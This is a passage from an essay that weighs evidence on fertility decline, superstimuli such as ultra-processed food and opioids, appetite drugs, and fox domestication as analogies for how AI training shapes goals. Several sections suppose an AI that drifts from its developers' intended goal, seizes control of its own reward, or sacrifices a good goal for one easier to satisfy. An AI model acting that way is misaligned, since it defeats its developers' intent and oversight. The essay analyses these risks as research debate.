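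Pritchett also thinks price is unlikely to matter much, because contraception costs so little compared with raising a child. He estimates that a year of contraception costs about $15.50, which is 1% of the income of a family of four living on a dollar a day per person. Poor households spend 1% to 3% of their income on tobacco. An Indonesian study estimated that doubling the price of every method would reduce the share of couples using contraception from 43% to 40%.

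Not everyone accepted Pritchett's conclusion. According to the Guttmacher Institute, the demographer John Bongaarts analysed surveys from 18 countries and found that the extent to which women use contraception to act on their preferences varies with the level of fertility. Günther and Harttgen later re-tested Pritchett's claim and mostly confirmed it, but found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than others to have the number of children they wanted, according to *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, a commentary from the advocacy group C-Fam.

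If Pritchett is even roughly right, the usual picture of contraception leaves out that women wanted a certain number of children as well as sex. The informed pleasure-seeker in the worked example ends up with almost no children, whereas women in these surveys wanted between two and eight and generally had about that many. The number they wanted changed with their circumstances.

### Two experiments in Bangladesh

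Surveys can't show what would have happened if contraceptives had been easier for the same women to get. Researchers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, twice tried to find out.

In 1975 researchers randomly divided the villages into two groups and brought free pills and condoms to every household in one of them. The other group had only the regular government programme. Pritchett reports that in the second year the fertility rate was 1.8% higher in the villages with free deliveries.

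The second programme began in October 1977 and was far more ambitious. *Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) describes a population of about 200,000 people in 149 villages, split fairly evenly between the programme area and a comparison area. Each area was a block of neighbouring villages rather than a set chosen at random, though the two had been similar beforehand. A local woman visited each wife every two weeks, offering injections and other methods as well as the pill, and helping with side effects. These visitors were usually married, educated and users of contraception themselves. From 1982 the programme added health care for mothers and young children.

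This time births fell quickly. Contraceptive use in the programme area rose from 7% to 33% within 18 months, and by 1980 its total fertility rate was 5.1, against 6.7 in the comparison area. In *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, Joshi and Schultz (2013) estimate that fertility fell by about 17% in the programme villages and find that the difference lasted nearly two decades.

Barham and colleagues followed 1,820 women until 2012, when all of them were about 40 or older. After adjusting for the women's backgrounds, they compared lifetime births in the two areas:

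| Women born | Average births, comparison area | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 7.20 | 0.52 fewer |
| 1950–1961 | 5.72 | 0.67 fewer |
| 1962–1973 | 4.30 | 0.50 fewer |

The lifetime effect is smaller than the early gap of 1.6 partly because the comparison area got the same services in 1989, and partly because some women had used contraception to wait longer between children. Between 1977 and 1984, contraceptive use in the programme area rose from 6.8% to 26.3% among women who wanted more children, but only from 45.6% to 49% among those who wanted no more.

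The programme therefore made a real difference, but the second column of the table shows that the youngest women in the comparison area had 2.9 fewer births than the oldest, more than four times the programme's largest effect. Contraceptives were reaching those villages too, so changing wants can't explain the whole difference. Still, most of the decline in the programme area would evidently have happened without the special programme.

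The programme used medical knowledge both to prevent births and to keep children alive. For the two younger groups, the difference in the number of children between the areas was therefore considerably smaller when Barham and colleagues counted only those who survived. Counting births alone makes such a programme look worse for passing on people's genes than it was.

Pritchett doesn't regard Matlab as a counterexample to his view. He says the second programme not only made contraceptives free but also spared women the travel, the search for information and some of their families' disapproval. He calculates that each birth it prevented cost $180 in 1987, or 120% of Bangladesh's income per person. Frequent visits from a respected neighbour may also have changed what some women wanted, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of easier access.

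### The Pill and the Comstock laws

In the United States, the effect of contraception can be tested among women who already wanted fairly small families. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which banned sending contraceptives by mail, and most states passed their own laws. Some of these state laws banned the sale of contraceptives and others didn't, mostly because of differences in wording. *Momma's Got the Pill* (Bailey, 2009) uses this difference. Wording from the late 1800s should have little to do with how many children couples wanted in 1960, so if births fell more slowly where sales were illegal, the law is a likely reason.

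She concludes that the Pill accelerated the decline in births to married women after 1960. According to a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), the birth rate of married women in states with sales bans would have been about 8% lower without the bans. That is a modest part of the overall decline, since the American fertility rate roughly halved by the mid-1970s. But the 8% is an estimate of the bans' effect, and the Pill's own effect may have been larger because women could sometimes get round a ban by crossing a state line.

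Such estimates depend on reading old laws correctly. In *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, Myers rechecked the statutes used in several studies of young women's access to the Pill and corrected how those laws had been classified. She also objects that two of the studies left out the Comstock laws, which kept the Pill from married women in some states in the early 1960s.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

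The cleanest test of price comes from Burkina Faso, where women have nearly five children on average. For *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (2024), Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues recruited 14,545 households in 499 villages. Each household included a married woman aged 17 to 35 who was not known to be pregnant and had no baby under six months old. The economists randomly chose 50 of 100 health centres and gave women near them vouchers for free contraception, which lasted from 2018 to 2021. Women near the other 50 got a 10% discount. An implant, the most popular method, normally cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, in villages where half the people lived on $250 a year or less.

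Over the three years, 62% of the women with the small discount had a baby. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a fall of more than 4.1 points with 95% confidence. About 53% of women in each group used modern contraception. Women offered it free were slightly more likely to redeem their vouchers (17% against 14%), but most of those who did would apparently have paid for contraception anyway.

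Dupas and colleagues then looked at women who seemed most likely to benefit. About 38% of women in the study had what aid agencies call an unmet need, meaning that they didn't want a child within two years and weren't using contraception. Free vouchers had no significant effect on births in this group, or among women who had said they couldn't afford contraception. Women living within two kilometres of a health centre seemed to use more contraception, which suggests that distance matters, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

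Mistaken beliefs may have made women want more children. On average, the women thought that 20% of children die before the age of five, when the true figure was about 10.5%. The economists showed some households the real figures for their province. They also organised debates or films in 300 villages, where people heard both sides on family size and then voted. Neither changed the number of births, and the women who saw the death rates didn't revise their estimates. Almost 30% had lost a child, so they may have trusted their own experience more than the figures.

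The economists' explanation is that people in these villages want large families. On average, women wanted six children and men wanted nine. Most people (81% of women and 74% of men) said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. Men expected only one child in five to send home enough money to support them, so having several is a form of insurance. Children also work on the farm, and some women said they would be less happy with fewer children.

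This case is the reversed version of the worked example, in which a child adds units instead of taking them away. Nine in ten of these women had heard of contraception, nearly half had used it at some point, and many could get it free for three years, yet they went on having children because they wanted them. So whether knowledge of reproduction leads people to have more or fewer children depends on how much they value having them.

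### Why the studies disagree

How much a new contraceptive lowers birth rates depends on how many women are having more children than they want and how much better the new method is than what they already use.

| Study | What changed | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, 1975 (Pritchett) | Free pills and condoms at the door | None, or slightly more |
| Matlab, 1977 (Barham and colleagues) | Regular visits, more methods, health care | 0.5 to 0.7 fewer over a lifetime |
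| United States (Bailey) | Legal sale when the Pill arrived | About 8% lower among married women |
| Burkina Faso (Dupas and colleagues) | Full subsidy instead of a 10% discount | No detectable change |

Many American women in 1960 had as many children as they wanted by the age of 30. For more than a decade after that, a torn condom could mean another child, so a more reliable method prevented births they were already trying to avoid. The average woman in the Burkina Faso trial was 28, had been pregnant three or four times and wanted six children, so even a perfect contraceptive would at most have helped her choose when to have the next one.

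The experiments also differ in what they offered besides contraceptives. Matlab's second programme included counselling, as did two others that lowered births, in Ghana and Malawi. A programme in Ethiopia offered contraceptives on credit and nothing else, and births didn't fall significantly. Messages can also discourage contraception. For *The Media or the Message?* (2021), Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen gave radios to 1,500 women in Burkina Faso, where eight of 16 local stations were broadcasting a family planning campaign. In areas without the campaign, women who got a radio reduced their use of contraception.

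Three years may be too short to show the full effect of free contraception. Young people who grow up with it might come to want smaller families, and no trial has lasted long enough to test this. But Dupas and colleagues estimate that, if the effect stayed the same, thirty years of free access would reduce a woman's lifetime births by at most about a third of a child.

None of these studies tested what happens without any contraception. If every method vanished, including withdrawal, couples who want two children would have to give up sex for most of their marriage or have a larger family, and birth rates would surely rise. So contraception is probably necessary for families as small as Europe's are now. The evidence only counts against the idea that the arrival of contraception made people stop at two.

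### Status in place of children

If changing wants caused much of the decline in birth rates, something must have become more attractive than another child. One candidate is status, which people also evolved to seek.

In nonindustrial societies, men with higher status still tend to have more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies. It counted wealth, hunting skill, political influence and physical strength as signs of status, and measures such as surviving children, births and number of wives as reproductive success. The overall correlation was 0.19. If the standard deviation in surviving children were about 2.5 (an invented figure), a man one standard deviation above average in status would have about half a child more than the average man. The correlation was 0.18 among both foragers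 and farmers. These correlations are far weaker than the 0.80 between rank and mating among males of other primate species, but an advantage of this size adds up over many generations.

In rich modern societies, by contrast, successful people often have fewer children than others. The demographer Daniel Vining called this change "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology" in the subtitle of his 1986 article *Social versus Reproductive Success*. He asked why it happens if evolution made people seek status because status led to more children.

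For *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse asked men in Quebec about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions would have followed without contraception. The estimate was clearly higher for men of higher status, but they did not have more children. Pérusse proposed that contraception and monogamy had broken the link between status and number of children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that researchers who study industrial populations often count sexual partners instead of children for this reason.

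Pérusse's result fits Soares's argument almost perfectly. High-status men still got what status had always brought men, except for the additional descendants. Newer data complicate this. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in several industrial countries, richer men have somewhat more children than poorer men, largely because more poor men have none. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* finds a similar pattern for test scores in military records. It compares brothers, which removes the effects of growing up in different families. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. Success may still help men find partners, even though it no longer brings them large families.

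The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan thinks the conflict comes from how parents raise their children. People evolved to want wealth and standing for their families, and to weigh these against having another child. For most of human history, these motives helped people pass on their genes, because children of poor, low-status parents often died. In an economy that rewards education, parents can spend almost without limit on each child, though nearly all children survive however much their parents spend. Parents therefore keep buying advantages that no longer lead to more grandchildren.

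The Swedish families that Goodman and colleagues traced behaved as Kaplan would expect. People who grew up with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, and were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off, and some reached the great-grandchildren. Sons of high-status parents had more children, but this advantage disappeared in the next generation. The extra schooling didn't lead to enough additional descendants to make up for having fewer children.

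*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists Kaplan's account beside several others, including one in which contraception separated sex from reproduction faster than evolution could respond. That account has trouble explaining why France's decline began so early. Kaplan's fits the timing better, though it doesn't explain why French peasants felt the pressure before English factory workers did.

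Competition between drives suggests a different danger for AI from the one Soares describes. The desire for children and the desire for status both served fitness in the old environment, so there was little selection pressure on which should win if they conflicted. When schooling became expensive and useful, many parents had fewer children for the sake of status, though having children is much closer to fitness. An AI could likewise learn several goals that never conflict in training, including a fairly good one, and later sacrifice the good one because its new situation makes another easier to satisfy.

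### Fewer children than people want

The world's fertility rate is 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' latest estimates, *World Population Prospects 2024*. The replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before, is about 2.1 in countries where few children die and somewhat higher elsewhere. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a lower estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think the world has already fallen below replacement and the population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations expects. They may be right, since many recent births in poor countries go unrecorded and every estimate involves some guesswork.

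These figures also reflect people not having the number of children they want. The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) surveyed some 14,000 people in 14 countries that hold 37% of the world's population. About one in five said they would not have the number of children they wanted, and most of these expected to have fewer, UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy* reports. Money was the most common obstacle, and 39% of respondents gave it as the main reason, according to Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025). In the same survey, 32% of women had been through an unintended pregnancy, and 23% had at some point wanted a child and been unable to have one, GMA News reports.

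People who can't afford a child they want are a poor example of humans using growing power to pursue a proxy for fitness. Some of them would have more descendants if they had more money, so low birth rates overstate how far human wants have moved from fitness. But in most rich countries, people say they would like only about two children. A couple there could usually raise five or six if that mattered more to them than a larger home, a career or free evenings, and few regard stopping at two as a failure.

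## Does understanding a superstimulus strengthen its pull?

Writers on AI often cite both contraception and superstimuli as cases where an evolved drive leads to something other than what selection favoured. Couples who stop at two children know how reproduction works and act on that knowledge, while a gull chick that pecks at a painted stick mistakes it for its mother. The chick is therefore poor evidence for the warning that an AI will use its growing knowledge to serve its drives.

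The stick is a superstimulus: it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call this a "supernormal stimulus". People often count junk food and drugs as superstimuli too, and in those cases whether understanding strengthens the pull depends largely on who understands what.

### Gull chicks and jewel beetles

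An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip, and a newly hatched chick pecks at the bill to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the end drew more pecks than a realistic model of a parent's head. Because of this result, Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* included an extremely long, thin bill among the models shown to another species. Very young chicks peck at all sorts of objects, but within about a week experience leads them to respond best to things that look like an adult gull. So the little that a chick learns probably weakens the rod's pull.

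Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a worse mistake in 1983. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass and rows of small bumps resembled a female's wing cases. The males kept going until someone pulled them off, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. Some fell off with heat exhaustion. Ants were biting one male at the side of a bottle, and another male lay dead about an inch away.

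The brewers had not designed their bottles to attract beetles. The beetles had learned nothing new and had the same drive as their ancestors, but there were now bottles on the ground. This distribution shift fits the weak reading of the contraception argument, that old drives persist in new surroundings with unpredictable results. It is not evidence about what happens as a creature gets cleverer. A cleverer beetle might have noticed that it was mating with glass, but it might not have stopped, since people respond to pictures of naked strangers while knowing that they are pictures.

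### Foods that companies find by trial

A company can discover a superstimulus without understanding it, by making many versions of a product and keeping the ones that sell. The journalist Michael Moss describes how the consultant Howard Moskowitz helped develop a new flavour of Dr Pepper by preparing 61 formulas and holding nearly 4,000 tastings. Moskowitz had to find out which version people liked best, but not why.

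Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and frozen pizza, are industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. Some of their appeal may be accidental. The nutrition researcher Kevin Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that manufacturers remove water from these foods to preserve them, which leaves more calories in each bite.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested how such foods affect appetite. They kept 20 adults on a hospital ward and gave each two weeks of ultra-processed food and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order. The meals on both diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet.

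Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why they overate on the ultra-processed diet. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. On the unprocessed diet, people tended to pick fruit, vegetables and other foods with few calories for their weight. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the same trial, reports that the unprocessed meals were 57% heavier than the ultra-processed ones but contained about 720 calories instead of 830. The old cues to stop eating, such as a full stomach and tired jaws, apparently still worked on unprocessed food.

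Later trials changed parts of the comparison. Hall's second trial separated the effects of calorie density and "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine fat with sugar or salt, or carbohydrate with salt. In an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, he described results from the first half of the participants. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Dicken, Jassil and colleagues delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England, and both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 Dutch adults only ultra-processed meals, with textures that made people eat quickly in one fortnight and slowly in the other.

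| Trial | Comparison | Extra calories a day | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Ultra-processed or unprocessed, two weeks each | 508 | Up 0.9 kg or down 0.9 kg |
| Hall's second trial (CSPI) | Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable, or minimally processed | About 1,000 | Up about 0.9 kg in a week on the ultra-processed diet |
| Dicken and colleagues | Ultra-processed or minimally processed, eight weeks each | 327 (self-reported) | Down 1% or down 2% |
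| Forde and colleagues | Fast or slow textures, two weeks each | 369 | No difference |

In a small trial that Nestle (2024) describes, people ate 813 more calories a day when their food was ultra-processed, which the researchers attributed to less chewing. *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health*, a 2025 trial in Denmark, found that 43 young men weighed more after three weeks of ultra-processed food than after three weeks of unprocessed food, even when the two diets supplied the same calories.

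Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, think that researchers have overstated these findings. They point out that the Danish men lost weight on unprocessed food rather than gaining it on the other diet, and argue that the effect in Hall's first trial was fading. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, and they calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks. But daily intake on the unprocessed diet also fell, by about 8 calories each day. If both trends were real, the gap was roughly 390 calories on the last day and closing by about 18 a day, so it would have taken about three weeks to disappear, and only if people had kept adjusting at the same rate. The review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* seems fairer. It covers some of the same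 trials and concludes that they agree about the short-term effects, while granting that the trials are small and brief.

Much like the beetles, the people in these trials didn't know why they were eating more, and nothing they had learned made them do it. Food companies know more, but their motive for using that knowledge is money, not the drive that the food exploits. The same knowledge can also reduce overeating. Hall found that people didn't overeat on an ultra-processed diet that was low in both calorie density and hyperpalatable foods. Forde and colleagues cut intake by changing textures so that people ate more slowly, and participants liked the food just as much. Whether a company would make such food depends mainly on whether the food would sell.

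### Electrodes and opioids

Brain science allows people to stimulate a drive directly, without food or a mate. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to send a small current into their own brains, some hundreds of times an hour. They found this by accident, after a rat with a misplaced electrode kept returning to the corner where it had received the current. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some spent so much of that time on stimulation that they did not eat enough to survive.

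These rats are often used to illustrate an AI that takes control of its own reward, but a rat doesn't know what an electrode is and could never have built the lever. The experimenters understood the device but weren't the ones pressing the lever.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a closer match in 1986, a woman with an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain, who controlled the current herself. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used the device all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She had the drive, worked out how to satisfy it more fully, and did so even though it badly harmed nearly everything else in her life. She also begged her family to keep the device away from her, and then demanded it back.

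Opioids have a longer history, and for most of it nobody could explain how they worked. People used opium for thousands of years before chemists isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century. Paul Janssen's company in Belgium made fentanyl around 1960 by altering the structure of known painkillers and testing the results on animals, more than a decade before anyone identified the receptors that opioids act on. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, which means that a much smaller dose has the same effect, not that it feels 50 times better. The smaller doses also make it easier to smuggle. Synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl, were involved in more than 70,000 American deaths a year in 2022 and 2023. Many of the people who died thought they were taking heroin or prescription pills. Here too, the people who made and sold the drug had most of the knowledge about it.

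The experience of anaesthetists suggests that understanding a superstimulus does not strengthen its pull. They know what fentanyl does, can judge a dose, and handle the drug every working day. David Warner and colleagues (2013) studied 44,612 doctors who entered anaesthesia training in the United States between 1975 and 2009. They found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 of them, or 0.9%, most commonly involving injected opioids. Some cases surely went undetected, and 28 of the 384 died. Still, nearly all of these doctors understood the drugs and had access to them, but did not misuse them.

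### Knowledge that weakens a drive

American soldiers in Vietnam could buy heroin that was cheap and so pure that most users smoked it. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed men who had come home in September 1971. About one in five said they had been addicted in Vietnam. Of those, about 5% became addicted again during their first year back, and about 12% did within three years. Around half had used a narcotic again at least once, so many had used the drug without becoming addicted again.

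The men knew how heroin felt both before and after the flight home, but their surroundings changed. At home heroin was expensive and weak, most users injected it, and the police and the men's families disapproved. The army had also begun testing urine before letting anyone board the plane. So Robins's study, like the beetle example, is mainly evidence of the effect of surroundings, although people often cite it as proof that addicts can choose to stop. Here, the change of surroundings helped the men. The study also counts against the idea that anyone who has found a powerful superstimulus will arrange the rest of their life around it.

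Appetite-reducing drugs are much better evidence that knowledge can work against a drive. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hunger-reducing hormone that the gut releases after a meal. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) found that people with obesity had fewer cravings on semaglutide and ate about 24% fewer calories over a day when they could eat freely. In a trial of 1,961 adults by John Wilding and colleagues (2021), those on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4% on a placebo. Ania Jastreboff and colleagues (2022) tested a related drug, tirzepatide, in 2,539 adults. Those on the highest dose lost 20.9% of their weight in 72 weeks, against 3.1% on a placebo.

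These weight losses are far larger than any weight gain in the food trials, though the drug trials also lasted far longer. The drugs also work in an unusual way. A sweetener satisfies the taste for sugar with fewer calories, whereas semaglutide makes people want less food. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a redesign of either chocolate or his own biochemistry, and the second option is now available by injection. However, the drive to eat returns when people stop taking the drug. Wilding and colleagues followed some of their participants for a year after they stopped and found that they regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

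This complicates the sixth step of the numbered argument, which holds that experience improves a mind's beliefs and plans without moving its goal closer to the intended one. People learned how hunger works and used the knowledge to reduce it. But they did so for their health, looks or comfort, which evolved drives also make people want, so they were weakening one evolved drive to satisfy others.

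### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares use sweet foods to argue that nobody could predict an AI's wants from its training. According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book says that an AI trained to get cheerful responses from users would later invent interactions it liked better than any cheerful response, just as people came to love ice cream.

Ice cream is a better example than beetles because the person who craves it may also understand how it is made. Someone making it at home may know that salt lowers the melting point of ice, which makes the ice cold enough to freeze cream. The cook uses that knowledge to make something more attractive than anything in the ancestral diet, and then eats it.

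The reviewer objects that animals' preferences are nearly always ordinary, since people like ice cream but don't drink jet fuel. New tastes do stay close to old ones in that sense, but what counts as close depends on the taste receptors. Sucralose is a sugar molecule with chlorine atoms attached, which no ancestor could have eaten, and it tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar because it fits the same receptor. Nobody designed it to be sweet. By the usual account, a chemist in London discovered its sweetness in 1976 when he misheard a request to "test" the compound as a request to taste it. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would probably not have predicted that people would pay for sweetness with no energy in it.

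Another reviewer, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, accepts this but thinks the example supports the opposite conclusion. Eating calories was only a means to reproduction. Where food is plentiful, the taste for sugar makes people obese, which the reviewer calls terrible for health and fertility. The reviewer therefore describes sucralose as "like a patch we designed" that brings behaviour closer to what evolution favoured.

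Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily drink containing either sugar or a mixture of sucralose and another sweetener, without telling them which. After 18 months, the children given sweeteners had gained about a kilogram less than those given sugar. The World Health Organization has nevertheless advised against relying on sweeteners to control weight, because long-term studies of people who choose to use them have had less encouraging results.

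The evidence on fertility is weaker. Huang (2026), in *Ultra-processed food intake and male reproductive function*, reviews studies that mostly link these foods to lower sperm concentration and weaker sperm movement, and calls the evidence suggestive rather than causal. In the Danish trial, levels of a hormone involved in making sperm fell on the ultra-processed diet, but sperm concentration did not clearly change. *Periconceptional ultra-processed food consumption in women and men* reports that couples took longer to conceive when the man ate more of these foods, but no consistent link with how much the woman ate. A couple who want two children can usually still have them after a few months' delay, so the effect on family size is probably small.

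The reviewer is right that sucralose does little or no harm to fitness. A fitness-seeker who was short of food would choose sugar, but one with a full refrigerator would probably choose the sweetener or water. Sucralose is therefore a weak example of people defeating what selection favoured. It is still a good example of people keeping a pleasure while discarding what the pleasure used to indicate. People do the same with contraception, where the loss of fitness is much larger.

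The reviewer also observes that nobody starves because they are too busy eating Splenda, a brand of sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that one open-ended preference is enough to make a whole mixture of preferences impossible to satisfy. The reviewer doubts this, because conflict between drives usually restrains people. The reviewer hates the mosquitoes in the back yard and could easily poison them, but doesn't because the spray would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. A commenter replied that the mosquitoes are not in a desirable position, since they survive only while they are not enough of a nuisance to be worth killing. That is a fair answer to anyone who finds the story comforting, but the commenter still accepts that a mind with several drives need not push any of them to the limit.

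### Makers, users and their other drives

The people who know how to make a superstimulus for humans are usually not the people who crave it. A snack company uses that knowledge to make profits and an experimenter uses it to get results. The warning about AI concerns a single system that has a drive and is clever enough to build whatever satisfies it, like a cook who makes ice cream and eats it. Rather few of the human cases therefore bear on that warning.

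| Case | Who had the knowledge | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gull chicks and beetles | Nobody | Old drives can misfire in a changed environment |
| Ultra-processed food | Makers, in part | The same, with makers pursuing their own goals |
| Rats with electrodes | Experimenters | The same |
| Illegal fentanyl | Mostly makers and sellers | The same |
| Returning soldiers | Users, before and after | A changed environment can weaken a drive's hold |
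| The woman with the electrode | The user, in part | Capability can serve a drive at great cost |
| Ice cream and sucralose | Makers and users | Capability can serve a drive, at little cost to fitness |
| Appetite drugs | Makers and users | Capability can also weaken a drive |

Someone who learns that a craving is left over from the ancestral world may endorse it, resist it or change it. People who drink diet cola endorse their taste for sweetness, and learning where it came from doesn't spoil the drink. The woman with the electrode tried to resist her craving, without much success. People on semaglutide change their appetite for as long as they take the drug. Their choice seems to depend on whether the craving interferes with something else they want, and hardly at all on whether it lowers their reproductive fitness. Some people lose weight in order to conceive, but they do it because they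 want a baby, and that desire is another proxy for fitness.

An AI with a single drive would have no reason to weaken it, however well it understood its origin, but an AI with several drives might well restrain or even remove one that interfered with the others. Its developers would benefit only if one of the remaining drives was close to what they had intended.

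## Does a deliberate selector get the goal it selects for?

AI developers choose the tests, watch the results and change the training when they dislike what they see. Natural selection had no aim, so it could not make such corrections when people began to use contraception. Animal breeders have worked much as AI developers do for thousands of years, so their results are some guide to what a deliberate selector gets.

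In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought animal breeding was a better one. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely behave that way across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until the humans it produced had abilities far beyond ours.

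Breeders control both what they select for and the environment in which they select, as developers do when they choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards. On this view, the fair test is whether dogs behave well around people, not whether they want descendants, because people kept the dogs that behaved well around them. Mostly, dogs do behave well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked, and the exceptions are largely breeds that people selected for aggression. If a child finds bullying rewarding, the parents can't rewire the circuit responsible, but a breeder can stop selecting for such a circuit.

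But dogs have never had much power. A superintelligent dog might decide that humans are poor owners and build replacements that never tire of throwing a ball. Defenders of the analogy accept this, but answer that careful breeders would keep selecting for good values while raising intelligence slowly.

Dogs are also an unclear example of deliberate selection. According to Trut's *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), biologists still disagree about whether people set out to tame wolves or wolves moved in near people on their own. The foxes she studied are a clearer example.

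### Foxes chosen for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting only for friendliness to people. He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His team didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any lasting change would have to be genetic. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. At seven or eight months the team graded the foxes, from those that fled or bit up to those that tolerated handling or wagged their tails. In the sixth generation the team added a higher grade, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

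Elite foxes made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that 18% of pups were elite by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

The standard formula of animal breeding shows why this went so fast. The change in a trait's average per generation is

R = h² × i × σ

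where h² is the heritability, σ is the standard deviation of the trait, and i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average. By the 1990s the team let only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. Choosing the best 5% gives an i of about 2.06 and choosing the best 20% gives 1.40, so the average for both parents is 1.73. Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter. If friendliness is equally heritable, then

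R = 0.35 × 1.73 × σ ≈ 0.6σ

per generation, and after ten generations the average fox would be tamer than practically any of the founders. Selection uses up some of the variation it works on, so the real change was probably smaller.

Belyaev expected other changes to come with tameness, because genes that regulate hormones affect much of an animal's development. From about the eighth generation, some foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, and later a few had short legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits stayed rare, with rates ranging from a few foxes in a hundred to a few in ten thousand. Tame pups also began to show fear at nine weeks or later instead of at six, which gave them longer to get used to people.

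Belyaev's experiment began with farmed foxes, so the popular story that ten generations turned wild foxes into something like dogs is wrong. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or drooping ears. White patches are now more common in Belyaev's line than in unselected farm foxes (12% against 1%), but the populations are small enough that chance could explain the gap. Biologists also disagree about why domestic animals share certain traits, and one proposed cause is disrupted reproduction (*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains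 the domestication syndrome*).

The main result still holds despite this criticism, since Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit different social behaviour. But Belyaev was strengthening a tendency that his foxes already had. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the experiment ended. Developers who start from a language model are probably closer to his position with the foxes, because a model trained on human writing can already imitate both helpful and unhelpful people.

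Belyaev got the trait he tested for and little else. His foxes are eager to please people, but the pups snarl fiercely at one another as they compete for a handler's attention. Some evidence suggests that their tameness lasts outside the cages, because several foxes escaped for days at a time and all of them came back. But Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild, so they may have come back because they were hungry.

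### Hens chosen by the cage

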